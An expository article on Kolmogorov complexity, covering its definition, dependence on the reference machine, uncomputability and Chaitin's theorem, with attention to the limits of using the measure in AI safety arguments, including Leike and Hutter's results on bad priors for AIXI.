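# Kolmogorov complexity and the limits of its use in AI safety arguments

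## Measuring an object by its shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that lets a machine with no other knowledge of the object reproduce it exactly. A short program can produce a file that repeats one letter a million times, but a program that produces a file of a million random letters must contain roughly the whole sequence. The measure belongs to algorithmic information theory, a field between computer science and mathematical logic, and applies to anything that can be written as a finite string of zeros and ones, including texts, pictures, proofs, programs, and the weights of a neural network.

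Writers on AI safety use Kolmogorov complexity to make claims about how complex a model's behaviour is, how complex a system that supervises the model must be, how short an explanation of the model could be, and which behaviours anyone could certify as safe. Their arguments depend on the exact definitions, including which constants may depend on which quantities.

### Machines, programs and theories

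A string is a finite sequence of zeros and ones, and a program is a string that a machine reads as instructions. The standard model of such a machine is the Turing machine, an imaginary device. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, Gács describes it as a control unit with finitely many states that reads and writes symbols on unlimited tapes, one cell at a time. This simple device can emulate computers of any known design. According to Church's thesis, which mathematicians generally accept, it can also compute anything that a definite procedure can compute. For most purposes, one can therefore think of a program as written in Java or LISP.

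A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine and an input for it, then does what that machine would do with the input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to a self-extracting archive. A sender who does not know whether a friend has the right decompression program puts that program in front of the compressed file and sends both.

A program may stop with an output or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, which will happen, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but no general method can show that a program will never halt. This matters when searching for the shortest program for a string. Nannen (2003) points out in *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* that even someone who already has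 a short program for a string faces a number of still shorter ones that may or may not halt, and whose output is unknown.

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic or of set theory. The only feature that matters here is that a program can list all the theory's theorems by working through every possible proof. Shen identifies the theory with that program. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Arithmetic and set theory can both express statements about program length, for instance that the complexity of the string 010100010 is greater than 765.

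### The definition

Choose one universal machine U and keep it. This is the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x means that U, running p, outputs x and halts. Running time does not enter into it. A program that needs a billion years to print x counts as much as one that needs a second, provided that it halts in the end. Another choice of reference machine shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x (the invariance theorem), and no program can compute K for every string.

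The measure has two versions. The plain version, which textbooks usually write C(x), gives the machine the end point of its program without counting that information toward the program's length. The prefix version requires that no valid program be the beginning of another valid program, so the machine can tell from the bits alone where to stop reading. For strings of n bits, the two versions differ by at most a constant multiple of log n. K(x) here always means the prefix version.

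### Three strings of a million bits

A program that prints a string of one million zeros can consist of a fixed instruction, "print n zeros", and the number n. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the length of a description of n as log n + 2 log log n bits, up to a constant, with logarithms to base 2. The first term covers writing the number in binary, and the second covers marking where it ends. For a million, this comes to about 20 + 9 = 29 bits, plus a constant for the instruction. The shortest program may well be shorter, since 29 bits is the length for an arbitrary number of that size, and a million is a round number with a short description of its own.

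A program of fixed size can compute the first million binary digits of pi, even though they look random. Its only input is the number of digits to produce, so the bound is again 29 bits plus a constant. The constant is larger because computing pi takes more code than printing zeros, but it does not grow with the number of digits.

Hidden regularity of this kind can serve as evidence, as in an example that Gács retells from Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory. In some country the ruling party wins 30 elections in a row, each with between 99 and 100 per cent of the vote, and in every second election the first digit after the decimal point comes from pi. If the elections are fair, this sequence of digits is about as probable as any other, so its probability alone gives no ground for complaint, but its description length can. A typical run of n decimal digits takes about 3.3n bits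 to describe, and this one takes about half of that plus the length of the program for pi. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of elections. With 30, the saving is about 50 bits, and the program for pi could be at least that long. With 3,000, the saving is about 5,000 bits, which is far more than the program needs and is strong evidence against fair elections.

For a million coin flips, there is almost always no program much shorter than one that contains the string and prints it. Every string has such a program, so K has an upper bound. By a bound that Shen proves, K for a million-bit string is at most a million bits, plus about 29 bits to state the length, plus a constant.

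That most strings come close to the ceiling follows from counting alone. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than 10 bits, one needs a program of fewer than n − 10 bits, and the number of candidates is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than an n-bit string, and each program outputs at most one string. So even if all of them halted and produced different n-bit strings, fewer than one n-bit string in 2^10 = 1,024 could have such a program. For a saving of more than 20 bits, the fraction is less than one in a million. The argument assumes nothing about the machine, so the limit holds for every programming language. Shen asks his readers why they should not buy a compression program whose maker promises to shrink every long file to 90 per cent of its size. The same counting shows that no lossless compression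 program can do this.

A counting argument shows that incompressible strings are very common without identifying any. No deterministic procedure can generate them at will, as Grünwald and Vitányi note, but a string produced by flipping a fair coin is overwhelmingly likely to be incompressible.

The coin-flip string has by far the highest complexity of the three and the least structure. K is the number of bits needed to reconstruct a string exactly, whether those bits carry meaning or noise. People who call a cathedral or a living cell complex have a different quantity in mind.

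K also differs from entropy, the older measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to transmit the output of a random source, whereas K is a property of a single string, regardless of its source. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that a source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, although each message may have an arbitrarily large K. On average, the two measures nearly agree. If a program can compute the source's probability distribution f, then the expected value of K is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most K(f) plus a constant.

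### Conditional complexity, shared information and functions

Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the number of bits in the shortest program for x if the program can also read y. If y is empty, K(x|y) equals K(x). If y is a long novel and x is the same novel with one misprint corrected, K(x|y) is small even though K(x) is large.

From this comes a measure of what two objects have in common. Write K(x,y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs both. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

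I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the number of bits that one saves by describing the two together. Two copies of the same million coin flips share about a million bits; two independent runs share next to none. Kolmogorov's own illustration was a map. It holds a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface, and the microscopic structure of its paper and ink holds none about the microscopic structure of the ground.

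The same quantity is, up to a constant, the number of bits that y saves in a description of x, and also the number that x saves in a description of y. This symmetry is difficult to prove, and it holds to within a constant only if the description of x uses the shortest program for y instead of y itself. That program contains slightly more information than y does, because its length is K(y), which no general method can compute from y. With y itself, the formula is off by a logarithmic amount.

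Computation can add only a limited amount to the information two objects share. Grünwald and Vitányi, following Levin, prove that if a function f transforms x and a function g transforms y, the results share at most I(x:y) + K(f) + K(g) bits, up to a constant, where I(x:y) is the information x and y already share. A 1,000-bit program can therefore add at most about 1,000 bits to the information a file contains about another object, however long the program runs.

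The bound uses the complexity of a function, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that returns the right output of f for every input. Addition has a low K even though a table of all sums would be infinite. To confirm that a program outputs the string x, one can run it until it halts and compare the output with x, but no finite number of trials can confirm that a program computes f on infinitely many inputs. A neural network's weights file is a string, while the weights compute a function, so the K of the file and the K of the function are different numbers.

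### Algorithmic probability and the coding theorem

Suppose that someone feeds the reference machine with coin flips in place of a program, tossing once whenever the machine asks for another bit. Some runs never halt. Others halt with an output. The algorithmic probability of x, m(x), is the probability that the output is x. Since any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n),

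m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output x.

Under the prefix condition, no valid program is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin flips can therefore begin with at most one valid program, so the weights of all valid programs add up to at most 1.

The coding theorem, which Levin proved in 1974, connects this probability to K:

−log m(x) = K(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

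Half of it is immediate. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) on its own, so m(x) is at least that large. The other half is less obvious. One could imagine a string with no short program at all but with an enormous number of long ones, whose combined weight made it probable all the same. The theorem rules this out, because whenever many long programs produce the same string, a short one exists as well. *The Coding Theorem — A Link between Complexity and Probability* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an elementary proof that shows where the short program comes from:

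1. Run all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and keep for each string a running total of the weights of the programs that have halted with it so far.
2. Whenever the total for x first passes a threshold 2^(−k), give x a fresh codeword of k + 1 bits, chosen so that no codeword is the beginning of another.
3. The supply of codewords never runs out. Those that go to x have a combined weight of at most m(x), and the values of m over all strings add up to at most 1.
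4. To decode a codeword, run the whole procedure again, wait until it hands out that codeword, and print the string that receives it.

The length of the shortest codeword for x is within about two bits of −log m(x), and the decoder adds only a constant because it is one fixed program. For plain complexity, the theorem holds only up to a logarithmic error.

The theorem is also a form of Occam's razor, since each additional bit of complexity halves the probability that a random program produces the object, to within a constant factor.

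Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, arrived at a similar quantity in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022). He objects that K depends only on the shortest program, although having many programs is another way for an object to be simple. For example, someone writing code to draw a three-dimensional scene must choose an origin and directions for the axes. These choices lengthen the program, but any others would have worked as well, so it seems wrong to count them toward the scene's complexity. Soares therefore proposes replacing K with the negative logarithm of the total weight of all programs for the object, so that two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program. This change can also reverse a prediction. If the data leave one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1, the shortest program predicts 0, but the total weight is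 greater for 1, at 3/32 to 2/32.

Commenters replied that the coding theorem already covers this and that for finite strings the two measures differ by at most a constant. Soares added notes to the post accepting this. One reviewer, who had learnt the result as a basic fact in a university course on the subject, called the post correct but was slightly frustrated that Soares had not realised the point was unoriginal. Soares maintains that a bounded gap can still matter, because a constant of only 10 bits allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 1,024. That is correct, but changing the reference machine can change K by as much or more, so a gap of this size gives little reason to abandon K unless one can also defend a particular machine.

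The reply is limited because the theorem is about finite strings. One commenter pointed out that for probability distributions over endless sequences, the gap is not constant and can grow with the complexity of the sequence's length. Soares had also stated his proposal for functions, and the proof does not carry over to them. It relies on a program that notices when others have printed the same string and pools their weights, but no program can tell in general whether two others compute the same function. The near-equality therefore holds for a file or a transcript, but extending it to a behaviour, in the sense of a function from inputs to outputs, requires a separate argument.

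### Origin and names

Three people arrived at the idea independently and for different reasons. Ray Solomonoff, who published in 1960 and 1964, wanted a rule for inductive inference that would assign probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, giving more weight to those with short programs. Andrei Kolmogorov, in 1965, wanted to measure the information in a single object. He wrote that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to a novel. Gregory Chaitin studied the length of programs for finite binary sequences in papers of 1966 and 1969. Solomonoff's first version used plain programs, and its weights added up to infinity. According to Nannen, Levin introduced the prefix version in 1974 to fix this. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) also credits Gács (1974) and Chaitin (1975) with the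 prefix version.

Kolmogorov complexity is also called algorithmic complexity or descriptional complexity. The last name is easily confused with "descriptive complexity", a branch of logic that classifies computational problems by how expressive a logical language must be to state them. The result is a kind of language, such as first-order logic, rather than a number of bits. Some papers on AI verification use "descriptive complexity" in the logicians' sense, and a property's high descriptive complexity in such a paper implies nothing about the length of the shortest program that computes it.

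## How the measure depends on the reference machine

The value of K depends on the reference machine. A program that prints a million binary digits of pi is shorter in a language with a built-in command for pi than in one where the programmer has to write out the calculation. The invariance theorem limits the difference between K_U(x) and K_V(x), the complexities of a string x on two machines U and V.

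### The invariance theorem

For any two suitable reference machines U and V, there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses interpreters. An interpreter for V, written for U, is a program i that makes U run whatever follows it as V would. In symbols, U(ip) = V(p) for every program p, where ip means i followed by p.

1. Let p be a shortest program for x on V. Its length is K_V(x).
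2. On U, the program ip outputs x, and its length is |i| + K_V(x).
3. The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |i|.
4. An interpreter j for U, written for V, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |j| in the same way.
5. Take c to be the larger of |i| and |j|.

An interpreter for V on U does not depend on x, so its length is the same for all strings. The online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives the core of the proof as K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V), where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest such interpreter.

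The word "suitable" excludes some universal machines. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes one such machine, U′, built from a universal machine U. If a program consists of some string q written twice, U′ does what U does with q. Given any other program, it prints 0. U′ can still compute everything that U can, so it is universal. But for every string except 0, the shortest program is twice as long on U′ as on U. The complexity of a million coin flips rises from about one million bits to about two million, and no constant bounds the difference for all strings. The proof fails because it relies on an interpreter, a fixed opening sequence that makes one machine accept another's programs as they stand. No such sequence exists for U′, which needs every program in duplicate.

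The theorem therefore requires optimal machines, whose complexity values exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008) construct one in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*. Its programs have two parts, a description e of some other machine and a program for that machine. The description and the bits that mark where it ends take up 2|e| + 1 bits, however long the second part is. They also state that every universal function is optimal. This is true if "universal" means that the machine can simulate any other machine when a prefix, fixed for that other machine, is added to the program, but Vitányi's example is universal only in a weaker sense.

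Ordinary programming languages can have the same defect. In a text file, a hexadecimal digit takes up eight bits but carries only four bits of data. If a language accepts data only in this form, a program that outputs an incompressible string must be about twice as long as the string, so the theorem does not apply to the size of the language's source files.

### A machine built to favour one string

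The theorem promises very little about any single object. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, illustrates this with a string s of a million coin flips and an ordinary reference machine U, on which s almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second machine, here called V:

- on the program 0, V outputs s;
- on a program that consists of 1 followed by y, V does what U does with y;
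- on anything else, V never halts.

V is optimal whenever U is, because V runs a 1 followed by any program for U just as U would run that program alone. The complexity of s on V is 1 bit. For every other string, the shortest program on V is the shortest program on U with a 1 in front, so the string's complexity is exactly one bit higher. The algorithmic probability of s rises from about 2 to the power of minus one million on U to at least 1/2 on V.

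The invariance theorem still holds. An interpreter for U on V is one bit long, but an interpreter for V on U has to contain s in some form, so it is about a million bits long. The constant c for this pair of machines is therefore about a million, which allows the complexity of s to change by that much.

The same construction can favour many strings at once. A machine that reads a 0 and then a ten-bit index can assign 11-bit programs to any 1,024 strings, again making every other program one bit longer. The order in which the machines and the string are chosen matters. If the two machines are chosen first, one constant bounds the difference between their complexity values for all strings, including strings far longer than the constant. But if the string is chosen first, someone can always find an optimal machine that gives it a very short program. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012)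 warn in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method* that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and that this matters most for short strings.

In the 1965 paper that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant without an arbitrary choice. But he expected estimates from different "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* almost as a definite number. A few hundred bits are negligible for a text that takes up millions of bits even after compression. His expectation is not a theorem, however, and it depends on a standard for which machines are reasonable.

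### When a comparison survives a change of machine

Many arguments need only a ranking, in which one object is simpler than another. Suppose that x is simpler than y on U by a gap of g bits, so that K_U(y) − K_U(x) = g. A move to V can raise the complexity of x by at most c and lower that of y by at most c. Hence

K_V(y) − K_V(x) ≥ (K_U(y) − c) − (K_U(x) + c) = g − 2c.

The theorem guarantees that the ranking survives if the gap g is greater than 2c. With a smaller gap, the ranking may or may not survive. If the lengths of both interpreters are known, K_U(V) + K_V(U) can replace 2c. For Müller's pair of machines, that sum is about a million bits, and a ranking with a gap of nearly that size reverses. On U, a 50-bit string is simpler than s by almost a million bits, but on V its complexity is 51 bits and that of s is 1 bit.

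Real interpreters give an idea of the size of c. The standard interpreter for Lua, a programming language designed to be small, takes up between 250 and 300 kilobytes when compiled, which is more than two million bits. If the interpreter in the other direction were equally long, the rule would require a gap of over four million bits. These figures are probably far too high, because a compiled file is only an upper bound on the shortest interpreter and contains error messages, library functions and other code that a minimal version could omit. Interpreters can be much shorter in binary lambda calculus, a language by the computer scientist John Tromp in which every program is a bit string that encodes a function. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes a little over 200 bits. If two machines had interpreters of that size in both directions, a gap of 500 bits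 would be enough to guarantee the same ordering on both, but a gap of 50 bits would not. An argument that an AI system will acquire one goal rather than another because the first is simpler also needs a gap large enough to guarantee the ordering.

### The search for a natural machine

If there were a principled reason to choose one reference machine, the constant would no longer matter. The simplest proposal is to pick a very small language. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff remark that anyone who regards one model of computation as canonical can adopt its complexity values and forget the constant. They cite Tromp's work on combinators, a handful of elementary operations from which one can build every computable function. A small language is harder to rig, since a definition of a few hundred bits has no room for a hidden string of a million bits. But there are several very small languages, each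 with more than one reasonable way of encoding its programs in bits, and deciding which is smallest requires measuring them in some language. The proposal therefore only limits the disagreement to perhaps a few hundred bits.

Müller tried to derive the choice of reference machine from the machines themselves. In his example, V can emulate U after reading one bit, while U needs about a million particular bits to emulate V. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard for other machines to emulate. To turn this into a definition, he set up a random walk that starts at any universal machine. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit. What it would do with the rest of its input defines another machine, and the walk moves there. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time,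 these shares would measure naturalness. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that doesn't depend on any single machine.

The walk does not settle into a stable pattern over the set of all universal machines. Müller shows this with an endless chain of universal machines M1, M2, M3, ..., in which machine n reads a block of n bits. If the block is all zeros, the walk returns to an ordinary machine; otherwise it moves to the next machine in the chain. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at M1, 3/4 at M2, 7/8 at M3, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M1 has at least a 28 per cent chance of never coming back. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

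Some smaller sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but then we have to choose a set instead of a machine. If one such set works, so does the set produced by relabelling every output by a fixed computable rule, and there is no basis for calling either one the original. Müller gives the physical example of a gas in a box. To assign a complexity to its state, we have to write the state as a string, with the positions of the particles before the velocities or after them, in one data format or another. Each convention is a relabelling of the others. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction, and the wider conclusion rests on this argument about relabelling. The argument also doesn't establish how large the remaining ambiguity is. If a 50-bit program converts one convention into the other and back, the two complexities differ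 by at most slightly more than 50 bits.

A third proposal, which goes back to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, accepts a machine only if the reference machine has a short interpreter for it. One can also require the machine to have a short interpreter for the reference machine, which excludes Müller's V. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that measuring the interpreters already requires a reference machine, so the problem of choosing one remains.

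### What a bad choice does to an ideal agent

Whether the choice of machine does lasting harm depends on the task. Solomonoff's prediction method weights all programs that fit the data so far, as in algorithmic probability, and predicts what the weighted majority of them predicts. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that when a computable rule generates the data without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. Switching to another machine changes this bound by a constant. A predictor with a badly chosen machine may make a million extra mistakes before it recovers.

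AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the method from prediction to action. It is an idealized mathematical agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter prove that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

The main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It takes any computable policy, however foolish, and adds one special environment to the agent's beliefs. This environment behaves as the agent ordinarily expects while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever deviates. If the environment has enough prior weight, the agent follows the policy as long as its ordinary beliefs give the policy an expected future value above a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

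1. The special environment starts with about 99 per cent of the weight, and the ordinary beliefs share about 1 per cent.
2. As long as the agent follows the policy, the special environment and the ordinary beliefs make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights.
3. A deviation brings nothing in the special environment and at most 1 in the others. Its expected value is therefore below 0.01.
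4. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from the policy, following the policy is the best action.

The agent never deviates, so it never finds out that the punishment does not exist. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can learn from its errors, but AIXI learns only about the actions it takes. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and its policy gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI does worse than random guessing for as long as it runs.

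The choice of reference machine also affects the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by the reward it achieves across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by this measure if AIXI and the measure use the same machine. But AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For some choices of the measure's machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

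Requiring short interpreters excludes another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the "indifference prior", which makes all actions look equally good to an agent that lives for m steps. One of the interpreters they give for it is m bits long, so it is easy to detect when the agent's life is long. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. Their interpreter in one direction takes only 7 bits for a threshold of 0.01, and the one in the other direction is roughly as long as a description of the reference machine, the policy and the threshold. For a policy as simple as "do nothing", all of these can be short, so a machine can meet the requirement in both directions and still ruin the agent's behavior.

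The result has limits. An agent that maximizes only the next reward still succeeds at prediction, because a threat about the distant future does not affect it. More exploration also helps. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more than AIXI does, and its average performance converges to the optimum on every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter are cautious about such remedies. BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent can meet this standard of optimality by walking into a trap where the rewards are poor and the best available policy is simple.

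### Whether Occam's razor becomes a convention

Philosophers have asked whether K can justify a preference for simple hypotheses if the choice of machine decides which hypotheses are simple. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the predicted next bit is a zero. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter and the prediction is a one. The two programs differ by a few dozen characters, so even a small constant can reverse their order. The word "gruesome" refers to Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle, in which a thing is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and "green"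 is the simpler word only in a language that takes it as basic.

Tom Sterkenburg argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that Solomonoff's framework gives the razor no independent support. On his analysis, choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a prior over computable hypotheses, and the substantive assumption is that the source of the data is computable. Leike and Hutter's proofs rely on the same freedom to choose the prior. They show that any universal prior remains universal after 99.9 per cent of the weight is shifted to a single computable environment.

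Defenders answer that the disagreement disappears as data accumulate. In the example of the zeros, a gruesome machine can favour the hypothesis that the sequence switches to ones after ten zeros, or after a thousand, but the weights of all such hypotheses add up to at most 1. Each further zero rules out one of them, so the combined weight of the rest shrinks toward 0, while the weight of "zeros forever" does not change. Eventually "zeros forever" outweighs the rest on the gruesome machine too. In general, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors converge with enough data.

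Neth accepts this result but doubts that it helps anyone who has to make actual predictions. No program can compute a Solomonoff prior, so the usual answer is to use computable approximations, but Neth shows that these do not always converge with one another. A defender can therefore guarantee that the choice of machine will stop mattering only by using a method that nobody can run.

The convergence reply also concerns prediction from a growing stream of data. When two fixed objects are compared, no further data arrive to reduce the effect of the choice of machine, and the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same on another machine only if the gap in complexity exceeds 2c.

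## Why the measure cannot be computed and high values cannot be proved

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, a gap between K(x) and K(y) would be useful only if someone could determine its size. No program can compute K for every string, and no sound formal theory can prove that even one particular string has a high value of K. Both results come from an old paradox about descriptions.

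### From Berry's paradox to a proof

In 1908 Bertrand Russell published a puzzle that he credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff give a version about the first bit string, in dictionary order, that cannot be described in fewer than 1,000 bits. Their wording of this condition has 106 characters, or 742 bits at seven bits per character. It therefore describes in 742 bits a string that, by definition, cannot be described in fewer than 1,000.

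The contradiction arises because the word "description" has no definite meaning here. Kolmogorov replaced descriptions with programs, and a given program either outputs a given string or does not. With that change, the contradiction proves that a certain program cannot exist.

Suppose that a 1,000-bit program could compute K(x) for every string x, and that the 1,000 bits include the few instructions needed for the following search:

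1. Go through all strings in order, shortest first.
2. Compute K for each one.
3. Print the first string for which K is at least 2,000, and halt.

The search must succeed, because only finitely many strings have a program shorter than 2,000 bits. The program must also contain the number 2,000, which takes about 18 bits by the formula log n + 2 log log n, so 20 is a fair allowance. This gives a program of about 1,020 bits that prints a string whose shortest program has at least 2,000 bits. This is impossible, so no 1,000-bit program computes K.

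A longer program does no better, because the target can always grow much faster than the number of bits needed to write it down. If the program had a million bits, the search could look for a string with a K of at least two million, and stating that number takes only about 30 bits. Changing the reference machine alters only the constants in this argument.

No program can compute K for every string in an infinite class, even one as simple as 0, 00, 000 and so on. Vitányi reproduces a proof of this that goes back to Zvonkin and Levin in 1970. It shows that a program that answers only when its answer is correct can answer for only finitely many strings. If it answered for infinitely many, one could run it on all strings in parallel, wait until it reported a value of at least m, and print that string. Such a value would eventually appear, because only finitely many strings have a K below m. But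 the whole procedure takes a fixed number of bits plus the few needed to state m, which for large m is far less than m. The printed string would then have a K below m, contradicting the reported value.

The condition that the program answers only when it is correct is essential. For plain complexity, there is a constant d such that the rule "the length of the string plus d" gives the exact complexity of infinitely many strings. This is because at every length, some string has a plain complexity of at least its length, and no string's complexity exceeds its length by more than a fixed constant. Only finitely many differences are therefore possible for these strings, so at least one occurs at infinitely many lengths. But no program can list infinitely many of the strings for which the rule is right.

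### What a search can still find

Upper bounds on K are easy to obtain and to improve. For any string x, the following procedure does both:

1. Start with the length of the program that contains x and prints it.
2. Run every shorter program for t steps.
3. If any of them prints x and halts, take the length of the shortest one as the new bound.
4. Double t and return to step 2.

The bound never rises and equals K(x) after finitely many rounds, so K can be approximated from above. However, there is no general way to tell when the bound has reached K(x), because some programs shorter than the shortest one found so far are usually still running, and any of them might print x later. A test for the final round would make K computable, which it is not. Nor can any program compute in advance how many steps will be enough. Vitányi shows that for any fixed number of steps and any margin of error, the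 estimate is too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings. Fixing a time limit in advance gives a computable quantity, but a different one from K, and file compressors also give only upper bounds.

K cannot be approximated from below in the same way. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff state a theorem of Kolmogorov's that if a program's output for each string never exceeds that string's K, its outputs are bounded. The proof uses Berry's search again. Suppose a 1,000-bit program, including the search instructions, produces guaranteed lower bounds and looks for a string with a lower bound of at least m. If it finds one, a program of about 1,000 + log m + 2 log log m bits has printed a string with a K of at least m, so m cannot be more than about 1,017. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, but a 1,000-bit method cannot guarantee more than a little over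 1,000 bits for them, however long it runs.

K can still be known for particular strings. For any given x, some short program prints K(x), because a program can contain the number. The theorem rules out a single method that works for infinitely many strings. On very small machines, it is even possible to identify the shortest programs. Vitányi notes that for Turing machines with fewer than five states, it is known which ones halt and how long they can run. But a reference machine has to run programs of every length, and no such survey can determine its complete halting behaviour.

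How much a string fails to reveal about its own complexity is also known. For a string of n bits, the plain complexity C(x) is a number of at most about n, so log n bits are enough to state it. Vitányi cites a result by Bauwens and Shen that, at every length n, there are strings for which

C(C(x)|x) ≥ log n − c,

where c is a constant. For a million-bit string of this kind, stating the complexity takes about 20 bits, and having the whole string to hand saves only a constant number of them. Vitányi describes most of the missing information as related to the halting problem. Strings of coin flips are not the difficult cases, since their complexity is almost certainly close to their length.

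More surprisingly, Bauwens, Makhlin, Vereshchagin and Zimand, whose work Vitányi summarises, proved that a program can take any string x of n bits and compute a list of roughly n² candidates, at least one of which is a program for x within a constant of the shortest length. They also showed that the length of any such computable list must grow at least quadratically in n. Teutsch later showed that a program can produce such a list in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

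For a string of 1,000 bits, this reduces the candidates from around 2^1000 to about a million, up to a constant factor. About 20 bits of advice would then be enough to identify a good one. But the candidates include programs that have not yet halted, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. The list therefore narrows the search but does not give a lower bound on K.

### The link to the halting problem

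K would be computable if the halting problem were solvable. Suppose someone had an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly tells whether any given program halts. They could go through all programs in order of length, skip those that never halt, and run the rest until one printed x. The length of that program is K(x).

The reverse also holds, and *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) gives the argument. Suppose someone has a table with the true complexity of every string of up to N bits. They can run the search from above until all its bounds match the table. If this takes B steps, then any program shorter than N bits by a suitable multiple of log N either halts within B steps or never halts.

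Suppose such a program p halted after more than B steps. Then the search could use p's running time as its time limit and reach the true values without the table. So a program consisting of p, the number N and some fixed instructions could find the complexity of every N-bit string and print one whose complexity is at least N. But this program would have fewer than N bits, so the string it prints would have complexity less than N, which is a contradiction.

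The argument also works with a much less accurate table. If the table gives only lower bounds that are at least half the true complexity, it still solves the halting problem for programs up to about half as long. So no program can give K to within a factor of two for every string.

How quickly one could decide the halting problem with an oracle for complexity depends on the reference machine. In *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, Milovanov (2026) constructs a universal machine for which no polynomial-time procedure can decide the halting problem using an oracle that identifies the random strings, meaning those whose plain complexity is at least their length. The result holds even for a stronger oracle that determines, for any x and k, whether the complexity of x is at most k. It answers a question posed by the computer scientist Eric Allender.

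Earlier work had shown that on a different universal machine, a polynomial-time procedure with an oracle for K can decide the halting problem. Without the time limit, the choice of machine doesn't matter, because Kummer showed that the oracle is enough to decide the halting problem on every universal machine. K is therefore uncomputable on all of them, and the choice of machine affects only how efficiently the halting problem could be decided from values of K.

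### Chaitin's theorem

No program can compute high lower bounds, and Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that they cannot be proved case by case either, even with a different idea for each string. According to Chaitin's theorem, for each sound formal theory there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any particular string x written out in full.

The proof uses a program that lists all the theorems of a formal theory. Suppose that for some theory T, this program and the search instructions below take up 10,000 bits. Let L be 11,000.

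1. Write a program that goes through the theorems of T one after another.
2. When it meets a theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than 11,000", it prints x and halts.
3. Stating the number 11,000 takes about 21 bits, so the program has about 10,021 bits in total.
4. If it ever printed a string x, that string would have a K of at most about 10,021.
5. But T is sound, so K(x) would also have to be greater than 11,000.

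The program therefore never halts, and T contains no such theorem. The argument uses soundness only in step 5. A theory that proves false statements could "prove" that any string is complex.

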